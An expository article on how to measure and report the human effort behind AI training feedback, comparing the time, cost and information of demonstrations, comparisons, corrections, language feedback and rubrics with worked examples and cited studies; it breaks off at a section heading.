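# Measuring and Reporting Human Effort in Training AI from Demonstrations, Comparisons, Corrections, Language Feedback and Rubrics

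## What a human oversight budget contains

A project's human oversight budget is all the effort people put into training an AI system by telling it what to do or judging what it did. They may write a good answer for the system to copy, pick the better of two outputs, correct or comment on an output, or set the criteria for a good one. A training procedure then uses these contributions to shape part of the system's behaviour. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots. Robots and game-playing programs learn from similar material.

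Researchers mostly report human effort as a number of items, but items can take very different amounts of time. Suppose two teams each train a summarising model on 10,000 labels, one using summaries that people wrote and the other using clicks on the better of two summaries. If writing takes ten minutes and clicking takes two (invented figures), the writers worked for about 1,670 hours and the clickers for about 330. Comparing the two models "at 10,000 labels" leaves out this fivefold difference. Times also vary within one type of label. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) took between ten seconds and five minutes to label a single preference pair.

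### Five forms of feedback

Take a short notice from a town council. The swimming pool will close from March to June while builders repair the roof, season tickets will run three months longer, and the library next door will stay open. A model summarises it as "The pool will close from March to June, and ticket holders will get refunds." The refunds are an invention. A person could respond in any of these ways:

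| Form | What the person does | What the data file holds |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Writes a summary from scratch | The notice and the written summary |
| Comparison | Reads two model summaries and picks the better one | The notice, both summaries and the choice |
| Correction | Changes "get refunds" to "keep their tickets three months longer" | The faulty summary and the repaired one |
| Error marking, a lighter kind of correction | Highlights "get refunds" and stops there | The faulty summary and the position of the marked words |
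| Language feedback | Writes "Tickets last longer; nobody gets a refund" | The summary and the comment |
| Rubric | Lists what a good summary must contain, with weights | The notice and the weighted criteria |

Demonstrations train a model by imitation, a step called supervised fine-tuning (behavioural cloning in robotics). The model reads the notice $x$ and assigns a probability to each next token, a word or piece of a word, in the human summary $y$. Training lowers the loss

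$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which shrinks as the model $\pi_\theta$ finds the person's wording more probable. As Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, note, this is often the same objective that developers use to pre-train the model on raw text. A less common route, which *RLHF-Blender* (2023) describes, assigns the demonstrated behaviour the highest possible reward and lets a reward model learn from that.

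A click offers no text to imitate, so developers first train a reward model, a separate network that scores outputs. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard method from the Bradley–Terry model of choice. In that model, the chance that a judge prefers one output to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))}}.$$

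Here $y_c$ is the summary the person chose, $y_r$ is the other one and $r$ is the score. The loss is $-\log P$. If the reward model scores the chosen summary 1.5 and the other 0.5, the person's choice has a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31, so training pulls the scores towards the human ordering. Reinforcement learning then steers the summariser towards outputs that score well. The click carries no precise information about strength of preference, so a choice against invented refunds looks the same in the data as a choice against a clumsy phrase. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out this limitation.

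Corrections resemble demonstrations, but they start from something the system did. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change $\Delta\xi$ to an existing stretch of behaviour $\xi$ such that the person prefers $\xi + \Delta\xi$ to $\xi$. Corrections tend to cover a few steps, while demonstrations tend to cover a whole episode, according to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Developers can train the model to imitate the corrected version. They can also train a reward model to prefer it to the original, as Casper and colleagues describe, so every correction includes a comparison that nobody had to make separately. Casper and colleagues rate corrections as relatively high in effort and dependent on the evaluator's skill.

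Annotators can mark where an error is and leave the training procedure to correct it. For example, a developer can attach a negative reward to the tokens "get refunds" instead of giving the whole sentence one score. Lambert describes a coarser version for mathematical reasoning, in which each step of a solution is labeled −1, 0 or 1 and a "process reward model" learns to predict the label. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) turns each span that an annotator dislikes into an artificial preference pair.

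Language feedback can include the reason for a judgement. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a humorous story about a profession. The comment "inappropriate" alone could mean that humour is wrong, that the profession is off limits or that the story should not involve real individuals. A sentence of explanation makes the meaning clear, but training on it takes an extra step. In one approach, a model revises its output in light of the comment, and the revision serves as a demonstration. Anthropic's Constitutional AI works this way, except that a model writes the critiques and people write only the principles behind them. In another approach, the model processes its output once with a hint in its context and once without, and training moves the predictions made without the hint towards those made with it. Lambert covers this technique under the name on-policy self-distillation.

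With a rubric, one person writes the criteria and another person or a model applies them. For the council notice, the criteria might be "gives the closing dates" (weight 5), "says that season tickets last longer" (3) and "stays within one sentence" (2). The faulty summary earns 7 of 10 points, and reinforcement learning can use 0.7 as its reward. Real rubrics are longer. One prompt that Lambert reproduces, for drafting rubrics on science questions, specifies 7 to 20 criteria, with weights from 5 down to −2 for common mistakes. A language model drafts those rubrics, which can reduce the human work to checking. Once a rubric exists, a model can grade any number of outputs with it without further human effort, which makes it unclear whether the "item" is the rubric, the criterion or the graded output.

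### Where the budget begins and ends

The budget covers human time spent on demonstrations, comparisons, corrections, language feedback and rubrics, whoever supplies it. It excludes computing costs, engineering and web text that people wrote for other purposes. It also excludes labels that a model produces, but includes the time people spend instructing that model or checking its work. This distinction matters for large datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, for example, used full human verification for fewer than 500,000 preference pairs and curated tens of millions more automatically.

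Some of the effort is fixed, meaning it does not grow with the number of items. In the summarisation project behind *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few labellers, talked through the disagreements and drafted instructions. New labellers then went through paid training, and the team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The rest is marginal time, the extra time each additional item takes. In the same project, this included writing down what each summary seemed to mean before seeing the original post, as well as choosing between summaries.

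If $F$ is the fixed cost, $m_k$ the marginal time for form $k$ and $n_k$ the number of items, the total is

$$T = F + \sum_k m_k n_k.$$

With 200 hours of preparation and two minutes per comparison (again invented figures), each comparison takes 14 minutes of human time if there are a thousand of them, but just over two minutes if there are a hundred thousand. A small academic study can therefore spend far more time per comparison than a large industrial one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of RLHF on text, leaves quality-control questions and the discarded work of poor labellers out of its label counts. In a short training run, this uncounted work "can easily dominate" the labels needed. It becomes modest when spread over several tasks, but researchers then need a rule for dividing it among them.

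Marginal time is also hard to measure, because much of it goes into reading or watching. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) cites an image-labelling study in which annotators spent about four seconds on rounds where they made no clicks. A count of clicks would record no effort for those rounds. Further labels take less time once someone has looked at the material. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that annotators of robot videos worked about 1.85 times faster per label when they judged several qualities from one viewing.

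A paper can count one labelling task as a single item or as dozens. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper from OpenAI, labellers ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The reward model's 33,207 training prompts therefore correspond to roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. Pairs from the same prompt were not independent. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they instead processed all the pairs from each prompt together.

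Several kinds of work usually fall outside the reported count altogether:

- Instructions. The InstructGPT team kept amending its own as labellers found them confusing or inconsistent.
- Trial periods. Candidates for the same project flagged sensitive text, ranked outputs and wrote sample demonstrations before the team chose its training labellers.
- Review. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second labeller often gave detailed feedback on a finished task and the first had a chance to respond, so one summary could absorb the time of two people.
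- Rejected work, including everything from labellers whom a project later drops.
- The researchers' own labelling. Authors annotated preference pairs for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Two InstructGPT authors each spent an hour hunting for the best text to place before the prompts of GPT-3, the baseline model, which is human effort on behalf of the competitor.

The amount of data a team collects from people can be larger or smaller than the amount it trains on. Lambert expects buyers of vendor data to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones, and thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model. The InstructGPT demonstration dataset, by contrast, contains more examples than people wrote, because the team built several training examples from one labeller-written instruction by sampling different sets of worked examples. A team that wants to repeat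 a project needs to know how much data its predecessors collected. For claims about how efficiently a method learns, the human effort behind the data used is the better figure, unless discarding data was part of the method.

A budget should also record what each label was used for. The InstructGPT reward-model dataset had 33,207 training prompts and 17,887 validation prompts, so validation made up 35 per cent of the total. Validation labels can affect the finished system even though they do not enter the loss. The summarisation team, for example, trained its main reward models from three to ten random starting points and kept whichever did best on validation data. Labels that guide such choices should count towards the method's human effort. Labels for final evaluation should be reported separately, because they measure the finished system and rival methods need them equally. The InstructGPT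 team partly made this separation by hiring another group of labellers, who produced no training data, to test whether its results held for other people's preferences.

### Cost ratio and substitution rate

Suppose a team counts all the human time involved and finds that a demonstration takes five times as long as a comparison. To choose between them, the team needs both this time ratio and the substitution rate, the number of comparisons that would replace one demonstration and leave the trained system equally good. If one demonstration replaces eight comparisons, demonstrations are the better use of time; if it replaces three, comparisons are. A common scale based only on the time ratio would favour quick feedback that teaches little, while one based only on the substitution rate would favour rich feedback however long it took to give.

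Studies often quantify either how long feedback takes to give or how informative it is, but not both. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study that trains models to imitate individual evaluators, explaining a judgement aloud took people roughly five times as long as making it. The spoken reasoning was also the most informative signal collected, but the timing doesn't show whether it was five times as informative.

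Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, put the two quantities into one inequality. Their buyer can pay for a correct answer, at price $\rho$, or for a comparison between two AI guesses, at price 1, within a budget $B$:

$$\rho\, n_{\text{lab}} + n_{\text{pre}} \le B.$$

Let $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ stand for the information in an item with a correct answer, an item with only a comparison and an item with neither. Under the paper's assumptions, the best purchase includes comparisons whenever

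$$\rho > \frac{e_1 - e_3}{e_2 - e_3}.$$

The left side is a cost ratio, and the right side functions as a substitution rate. If a correct answer costs ten times as much as a comparison but adds only four times the information, the data collected should include comparisons.

A second result limits this trade. Where correct answers hold information that comparisons lack, the error of the estimate grows without bound as the share of correct answers falls to zero, so no number of comparisons can replace all of them. A substitution rate therefore applies only to a particular mix of data. The paper also estimates statistical quantities and does not train a chatbot or a robot. In its test on real data, about the politeness of online requests, the researchers set the prices themselves and computed the comparisons from existing human scores. A buyer can use the inequality to identify which two numbers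 are needed, but has to find their values by timing people and training systems.

The remaining questions are whether the five forms can be converted into one unit and whether reporting that unit would change readers' conclusions. Conversion requires ratios that hold across tasks and interfaces. If a correction takes a third as long as a demonstration in one study and twice as long in another, a published conversion table would mislead, and each project would have to time its own people. Reporting matters most when results are close. Readers don't need a conversion table when a method wins clearly with fewer human hours, but a narrow advantage at equal item counts could disappear once time is counted if the winner's items took five times as long to make.

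## Units of effort and the theory of converting between them

Researchers who study how translators correct machine output have already had to define effort, and many use the three kinds that Krings proposed in 2001. Temporal effort is the time a translator spends on a text, technical effort is deleting, inserting and moving words, and cognitive effort is the thinking it takes to find a fault and choose a remedy. Typing and thinking both take time, so temporal effort results from the other two. Lesznyák (2026), in *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees’ translation and post-editing competence development*, still sorts research on translators' productivity by these three kinds.

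Krings's division also works for human feedback used to train AI. Minutes measure temporal effort, keystrokes and clicks measure technical effort, and a questionnaire such as the NASA-TLX is meant to measure cognitive effort. Projects also count items, money and bits of information, which the division doesn't cover.

### Minutes, keystrokes and mental load

Elapsed time runs from when a person opens a task to when they submit it, and server logs usually record both times. It includes waiting, which matters when a model retrains between corrections. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* describes a test of Crayons, an early tool for teaching a computer to classify pixels, in which ten users worked with two learning algorithms. One algorithm took longer over each update but generalised better, and users finished in three to four minutes with it, compared with more than ten with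 the other. Measuring only marking time would have left the waiting out of that comparison. However, elapsed time also counts interruptions as effort, so a labeller who opens a task, answers the phone and submits 40 minutes later is recorded as having worked for all 40 minutes.

Active minutes leave out such gaps, usually by stopping the clock after a set period without input. One physician used RootPainter3D to outline 933 hearts in CT scans, and the timings excluded any inactivity of 20 seconds or more. The last ten hearts took an average of 122 seconds with the model's help, compared with 421 seconds by hand. But a cut-off can also exclude the hardest thinking, such as when someone studies a blurred boundary for half a minute without touching the mouse.

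Software can log keystrokes and clicks exactly, but these measure only the physical work of a correction, not the reading. In *Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, Kreutzer and Riezler (2019) trained a translation system that chose, for each sentence, between a full correction, a marking of the correct words and training on its own output. They counted a correction as one unit per edited character and a marking as one unit per marked word. No translator took part, because they computed the corrections and markings from existing reference translations. In their printed examples, one correction counts as 59 units and one marking as 9. If a keystroke takes 0.2 seconds, a click takes one second and reading the sentence pair takes 20 seconds, then the correction takes 32 seconds and the marking 29, and the ratio between them falls from 6.6 to 1.1.

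The system learned to mix the options and came close to the quality of full correction with as little as a twenty-third of the human effort. The saving on marked sentences could be much smaller if effort were measured in minutes, but sentences on which the system trained itself would still take no human time.

The NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed in the 1980s, is a questionnaire on which people rate a task they have just done on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Researchers average the ratings into a score from 0 to 100, sometimes weighting each scale by how much it mattered to the person. The score can show that one of two interfaces is more exhausting even when both take equally long. However, it doesn't include duration. If a ten-minute task scores 80 and a two-hour task scores 40,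 the first was more intense, but the scores don't show which took more total effort. Multiplying scores by minutes would measure total effort only if 80 meant exactly twice the load of 40. Translation researchers also infer cognitive effort from pauses between keystrokes and from eye movements, which avoids relying on people's own ratings but requires equipment and a theory of what a pause means.

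### Items and money

Item counts are easy to collect and describe the dataset well, but they can omit work that people still do when a new tool reduces the count. With Cellpose 2.0, a tool for outlining cells, an annotator who corrected a model's outlines had to draw 167 objects by hand instead of 663, but still had to check the outlines that the model got right.

Spending is recorded in invoices and payrolls. It can combine fixed costs, supervision and different kinds of workers in one sum, which makes money the natural unit for a buyer. As a measure of effort, money depends on how the buyer sets prices. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, 20 cents for any task they completed. The median time varied seventeenfold, from 31 seconds for picking the older person in pairs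 of photographs to 525 seconds for counting spelling mistakes, so the same payment came to about $23 an hour for the first task and $1.40 for the second. Labelling by a paper's own authors or by volunteers can count as zero in this unit.

### From items to hours

The marginal time per item, which the previous section treated as one number, has several parts. Separating them gives

$$T = F + \sum_j n_j\left(\frac{r_j}{k_j} + a_j\right)(1 + q_j).$$

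$T$ is again the total human time, and $F$ is the fixed part of it. The sum runs over the forms of feedback $j$. For each form, $n_j$ is the number of items, $r_j$ is the time needed to read or watch the material once, and $k_j$ is the number of items that share that reading. $a_j$ is the time for the act itself, such as clicking, typing or speaking. $q_j$ is other people's review time as a share of the time spent producing the item.

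In an example with invented times, labellers make 3,000 comparisons of summaries. A labeller reads a notice and four summaries in three minutes, then makes three comparisons at 15 seconds each, and review adds 20 per cent to the time. Each comparison takes $(3/3 + 0.25) \times 1.2 = 1.5$ minutes, so all 3,000 take 75 hours. With 40 hours of preparation, the total is 115 hours. If the interface instead shows a notice and two summaries, which take two minutes to read, and the labeller makes one comparison, each comparison takes 2.7 minutes and the total rises to 175 hours for the same number of comparisons.

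The formula requires some decisions that a paper should state. If $T$ is meant to cover all the data collected, $n$ has to include discarded items. When a person compares two summaries and then comments on one, they have read the summaries only once, so any split of the reading time between the comparison and the comment is a convention. Using a constant $q$ also means assuming that review time is proportional to production time. This will often be wrong for demonstrations, since people can check a page faster than they can write one. In that case, timing the reviewers directly is better.

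### How many bits a person supplies

Bits could in principle measure every form of feedback. The answer to a question with two possible answers carries at most one bit on average, and less if it is predictable. If nine in ten judges would choose the same summary, a comparison carries 0.47 bits on average. A demonstration carries $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gave to the text, which is the supervised fine-tuning loss in base 2. If the model gives each token a probability of one in eight, a demonstration of 1,000 tokens carries 3,000 bits. If that demonstration takes 20 minutes to write and a comparison takes two minutes, the demonstration supplies at least 300 times as many bits per minute.

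*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning. Supervised training computes a loss on every token, while reinforcement learning often gets a single pass or fail after an attempt that may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Reinforcement learning still works, which is the puzzle the post starts from and a reason to be wary of treating bits as a measure of value.

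The one-bit ceiling limits the average information per answer over a long run, so a single surprising answer can exceed it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) argues that one label can provide many bits, because it can eliminate all but one of a large number of hypotheses. If only one of eight equally likely hypotheses predicts "yes", a "yes" provides three bits. But a "yes" comes up only one time in eight, and a "no" provides 0.19 bits, so the average is 0.54 bits.

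Most of a demonstration's bits may have nothing to do with quality. "The pool will close from March to June" and "From March to June, the pool will be shut" are equally good, and a writer has to pick one. If $Y$ is the text and $S$ is the standard the developer wants the model to learn, the total splits into two parts:

$$H(Y) = I(Y;S) + H(Y \mid S).$$

The first part is information about the standard, and the second is what remains unpredictable about the text once the standard is known. If 1,024 summaries meet the standard equally well and the writer picks one at random, ten of the bits only identify which one was picked. The split depends on the developer's purpose. If the developer wants the model to copy a house style, some of those ten bits would count as information about the standard.

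Relevant bits can also differ in value. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* gives the example of a four-pixel image in which either of two corrections would settle one unknown pixel and so supply one bit. The evaluation weights one of these pixels at a half and the other at an eighth, so settling the first reduces the error four times as much. In a second version, all pixels have equal weight, but the model starts out confidently wrong about one of them. A pair of marks that supplies two new bits reduces the error by 0.5, while a pair that supplies one new bit and fixes the confident mistake reduces it by 0.75.

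*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) expresses the distinction as a product. If an answer supplies $b$ bits, the learner's agreement with the true preferences changes by $(2^b - 1)\,Q$. $Q$, which the paper calls aim, is the learner's current agreement minus that of the possibilities the answer rules out. An answer that rules out many possibilities can therefore help very little if they agreed with the true preferences about as well as the ones that remain.

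A comparison can have a full bit of entropy without providing any information about quality. A hurried labeller who doesn't notice the invented refunds in the council summary, for example, may as well toss a fair coin. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models such a labeller by multiplying the true difference in quality $\Delta$ by an attention factor $\beta$, so that the log-odds of the choice are $\eta + \beta\Delta$, where $\eta$ is any default leaning. When attention is low, the information in each label is proportional to $\beta^2$, so halving attention means about four times as many labels are needed for the same certainty. Under this model, a labeller who saves 30 per cent of the time on each label by halving attention needs about 2.8 times as long in total to reach that certainty.

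Random pairs may also be uninformative about the behaviour of interest. According to the analysis in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), the chance that a random pair is informative about one chosen kind of behaviour is roughly inversely proportional to the number of kinds. If half of all behaviour is irrelevant and the rest is split equally among five kinds, the chance is 9 per cent. With fifty kinds, it is 1 per cent.

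### Comparing or scoring

The best-developed theory of substitution covers whether to ask people for a score or for the better of two items, a narrower choice than the one between demonstrations and comparisons. Shah and colleagues found that direct comparison had the lower error rate in all seven tasks they tested, even though scores seem to contain more information because any two can be turned into a comparison. They gave each task to 100 workers, who either estimated numbers or picked the larger of two. Workers who estimated distances between American cities put 46 per cent of pairs in the wrong order, while workers who compared the distances directly got 17 per cent wrong. People evidently don't compare items by scoring each one and subtracting.

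Comparisons were also faster in every task. For the city distances, the median time was 84 seconds for comparisons and 305 for estimates. But these times cover the whole task, and two items require two estimates but only one comparison. If each of the ten photographs in the age task appeared in only one pair, workers made five choices in 31 seconds or ten estimates in 70, about six seconds per choice and seven per estimate.

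To find out when the lower noise compensates for the coarser answer, Shah and colleagues assume that each of $d$ items has a fixed hidden quality. A score is that quality plus random noise with variance $\sigma_c^2$. A comparison gives only the sign of the difference between two qualities after adding noise with variance $\sigma_o^2$. The noise is independent and has the same variance for everyone, the qualities lie within known limits, and the $n$ judgements cover all the items or pairs evenly. For scores, the best achievable worst-case error per item is

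$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}.$$

For comparisons, the error lies between $0.0008\,\kappa$ and $5/\kappa^2$ times $d\,\sigma_o^2/n$, where $\kappa$ depends on how large the quality differences are relative to the noise. As judgements accumulate, both errors shrink at the same rate. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) concludes that the choice between the two methods depends on the noise and the range of qualities, not on the number of samples or items.

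This is a useful result about scaling, but it provides no exchange rate, because $\kappa$ is never more than a quarter and the upper bound is therefore at least 400,000 times the lower one. Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few answers of each kind to questions whose true answers are known, and measuring the noise. In their own data, comparisons gave a much lower squared error for city distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a slightly higher one for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350).

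The theorem also holds the number of judgements fixed, while a project has a limited number of hours. If each judgement takes time $t$, then $T$ hours yield $T/t$ judgements, and the error becomes proportional to $t\sigma^2$. A method that takes half as long per judgement can therefore have twice the noise variance and reach the same error, apart from the unknown constants.

Some questions cannot be answered with comparisons alone, however many a project collects. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) consider two models, one that removes a dangerous medical error on one prompt and one that improves the style on two. The second wins more comparisons, though most people would want the first. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only such comparisons can pick the most preferred model in every case, because they don't measure how much each improvement matters.

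Their remedy is to ask labellers what they would pay for the better answer. If these figures cover every prompt and pair of answers, and utility is proportional to money, training finds the preferred model. Five labellers supplied more than 25,000 figures and reported informally that each figure took 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain comparison. That is a small increase if the strength of preference matters to the result. But the labellers never had to pay, so the figures may be less reliable than real purchases.

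### Every form as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and language into a single model. They treat each as a choice from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, some of which the person never sees listed. The probability of choosing option $c$ is

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}.$$

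Here $r$ is the reward function that the system is trying to infer, and $\psi$ translates an option into behaviour. $\beta$ describes how reliably the person picks the best option. The choice is random when $\beta$ is zero, and mistakes disappear as it grows. For a comparison, there are two options and the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. A demonstration is a choice among everything the person could have done. For a correction, the options are all the adjustments they could have made, and for an instruction, all the instructions they could have given. Switching a robot off is also informative, because the person could have let it continue. A rubric most resembles what Jeon and colleagues call a proxy reward, which a designer chooses from the reward functions they might have written.

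To combine several pieces of feedback, the system multiplies their probabilities. This assumes that they are independent once the reward is fixed, which can fail, as when a tired labeller makes the same mistake all afternoon. The system can also request whichever form of feedback it expects to be most informative next. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were best early on and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. The substitution rate therefore changed during training even though the person and the task stayed the same. Their selection rule has no term for human time, though they note that adding one would be straightforward. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* applies the same model to six types of feedback, including ratings and descriptions.

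The conversion between demonstrations and comparisons depends heavily on $\beta$. For example, suppose a robot can take 100 actions. Exactly one of four candidate actions is right and has a reward of 1, and the other 99 actions have a reward of 0. A demonstrator chooses among all 100 actions, while a comparison offers two of the four candidates.

| Reliability of the person | Information in a demonstration | Information in a comparison |
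|---|---|---|
| Low ($\beta = 1$) | 0.01 bits | 0.08 bits |
| High ($\beta = 10$) | 1.99 bits | 0.50 bits |

The unreliable demonstrator usually does one of the 96 irrelevant things, which a comparison excludes. The comparison provides about eight times as much information as the demonstration in the first row and a quarter as much in the second. If a demonstration takes five times as long as a comparison, the comparison provides more information per minute in both rows.

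Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found this reversal in simulated navigation tasks. They also found that overestimating $\beta$ did more harm than underestimating it, because a system that overestimates it treats mistakes as deliberate. They propose estimating $\beta$ for each form of feedback on a task whose reward is already known. In a study with seven people, they made demonstrations difficult by having the controls slip. Estimating $\beta$ improved learning from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The study is small, and the slipping controls built in the advantage for comparisons, but it shows that changing the interface can alter the value of a demonstration as well as the time it takes. Their calculations leave out time and mental burden.

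Giving each form its own $\beta$ may still be too coarse. In Xing's model, attention varies from one comparison to the next, which can mislead a reward model even when most judges get every pair right. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. If judges notice the gap between B and C far more easily than the other gaps, a Bradley–Terry reward model can rank B above A, and more comparisons of the same kind won't correct it. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, inconsistency of this general type makes up 4.2 per cent of the variation, against the 2.5 per cent expected by chance. Xing points out that pooling different voters and prompts could produce the same pattern, so inattention is only one possible explanation.

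*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) measures how hard it is to learn from different kinds of language feedback. In one example, the learner must find a hidden solution of $L$ steps, with $|\mathcal{S}|$ possibilities at each step. The measure grows with the number of attempts that can still leave the learner uncertain about the reward. The right-hand column applies it to five steps with ten possibilities each, ignoring constants.

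| What the teacher provides | Difficulty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert^L$ | 100,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert L$ | 50 |
| A correction of the first mistake | $L$ | 5 |
| The full solution | 1 | 1 |

By this measure, one correction is worth about ten error markings, and with a thousand possibilities per step it would be worth about a thousand. The results assume that the learner can tell which candidate solutions a comment rules out, and that comments are right on average. They also concern a single hidden solution, which one demonstration reveals at once. But a developer wants a model that can also solve the next problem, and a single demonstration may be worth much less for that purpose. Xu and colleagues do not count the teacher's time.

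### Is a physician's hour one hour?

Suppose two projects build datasets of medical advice. Project A uses 100 hours of work from physicians and 300 from general labellers, while Project B uses 20 hours from physicians and 500 from general labellers. The wage-weighted rows convert all of these hours into hours of general labelling at $15 an hour.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw hours | 400 | 520 |
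| Hours by skill level | 100 physician, 300 general | 20 physician, 500 general |
| Wage-weighted hours, physicians at $150 | 1,300 | 700 |
| Wage-weighted hours, physicians at $30 | 500 | 540 |

Project A took less effort in raw hours, but almost twice as much in wage-weighted hours when physicians earn $150 an hour. If physicians earn $30, as they might in a poorer country, Project A is again slightly cheaper. The two projects switch order when a physician's hour counts as 2.5 general hours. Raw hours measure how much of people's time a project took, and wage-weighted hours measure what it would cost to repeat in a particular labour market. Hours by skill level are the most useful figure to publish, because readers can combine them with a list of wages to calculate both measures, whereas neither measure can be calculated from the other.

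Skill also affects speed. If a physician answers in five minutes a question that takes a layperson 40 minutes of searching, the physician's answer takes less time but, at ten times the wage, costs 25% more. Wages also don't measure how much the model learns. A physician who picks the friendlier of two greetings is paid the full rate for a judgement that almost anyone could make. On a question about drug doses, even unlimited lay labelling may not be enough, just as Dong and colleagues found that comparisons could not replace every correct answer.

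### Which conversions carry over to another project

Within a finished project, converting items to hours and hours to money is accounting that requires records and stated conventions but no theory of learning. Applying one project's times to another is a forecast, because reading time depends on the material and $k$ depends on the interface. Converting clicks to minutes requires timings from the same interface, and no fixed rate converts either clicks or minutes to mental load.

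Substitution rates depend on the learner as well. Two users of BIFSeg, a medical imaging tool, drew scribbles to correct outlines of brain tumours, and researchers fed identical scribbles to two update methods that started from identical outlines. The overlap with the correct outline of the whole tumour was 88.1 per cent with one method and 85.2 per cent with the other. Human effort was the same in both cases, so a correction was worth more to one learner than to the other. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* gives a general form of this:

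$$\text{expected improvement} = I + e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}.$$

$I$ is the information the feedback contains about the evaluation labels, and $e$ is how far the learner falls short of the best possible use of that feedback. Informative feedback can still make a model worse if the update damages something the model previously got right.

A report of a substitution rate therefore needs to include the learner, its starting point, the task and the skill of the people training the model. The rate can change as the model learns, so a team that measures it on the first hundred demonstrations has to measure it again after ten thousand.

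## Time records for demonstrations and comparisons

Two OpenAI projects from 2021 published times for both demonstrations and comparisons, so measured figures can replace the invented ones used so far. Both projects trained versions of GPT-3 that are now outdated, but the timings are still useful because they measure how long people take to read, write and judge, and because one project timed these activities separately.

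### Summarising passages from books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, labellers worked through books, mostly novels, one passage at a time. For a demonstration, they read a passage and wrote a summary of up to 128 tokens, or about 100 words. For a comparison, they read the passage and chose the better of two model-written summaries. The same trained labellers, paid by the hour, did both tasks, so the difference in time isn't due to using different people.

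Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, writing a summary 4 minutes and comparing two summaries 1.5 minutes. A demonstration therefore took 6.5 minutes and a single comparison 4 minutes, a ratio of about 1.6. Reading made up more than 60 per cent of the time for a comparison but less than 40 per cent for a demonstration, so spreading one reading over several items saves proportionally more time for comparisons. The team typically collected three comparisons per passage, which should reduce the time for each to $2.5/3 + 1.5 = 2.3$ minutes. The measured average was only 1.8 minutes, probably because the three pairs usually came from just three summaries, so labellers had three summaries to read instead of six.

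| How the labellers worked | Minutes per item | Items in 100 hours | Time for a demonstration relative to this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration per passage | 6.5 | 920 | 1 |
| One comparison per passage | 4 | 1,500 | 1.6 |
| Three comparisons per passage, calculated | 2.3 | 2,600 | 2.8 |
| Three comparisons per passage, measured | 1.8 | 3,300 | 3.6 |

The time ratio more than doubles, from 1.6 to 3.6, when only the design of the task changes and the people, the kind of passage and the question they answer stay the same.

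The 3,300 comparisons in the last row are worth less than 3,300 separate ones. They cover about 1,100 passages, against 1,500 for single comparisons, and judgements about the same passage tend to be correlated. Three summaries can be ranked in only six orders, so a set of three comparisons carries at most $\log_2 6 = 2.58$ bits, where three unrelated comparisons could carry 3. The maximum for all 1,100 sets is about 2,870 bits. That is still nearly twice the maximum for 1,500 single comparisons, but it doesn't show which set of comparisons trains the better model.

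Demonstrations could share reading time too. With two summaries per passage, each would take 5.25 minutes, which is 2.9 times as long as the measured comparison, instead of 3.6 times. The team briefly tried this, asking for summaries of different lengths, but gave up because the summaries were too similar. A person who has just summarised a passage has to work to summarise it differently, while a model can produce three different summaries without human effort.

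The same appendix gives a second set of times. The system also summarised its own summaries until it had covered the whole book, and across these tasks a demonstration generally took 10 to 15 minutes, as did a set of three comparisons. At those speeds, people could produce 400 to 600 demonstrations or 1,200 to 1,800 comparisons in 100 hours. The ratio of comparisons to demonstrations is still about three, but a team that had planned on 6.5 minutes per demonstration would need roughly twice as many hours.

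### Answering questions from the web
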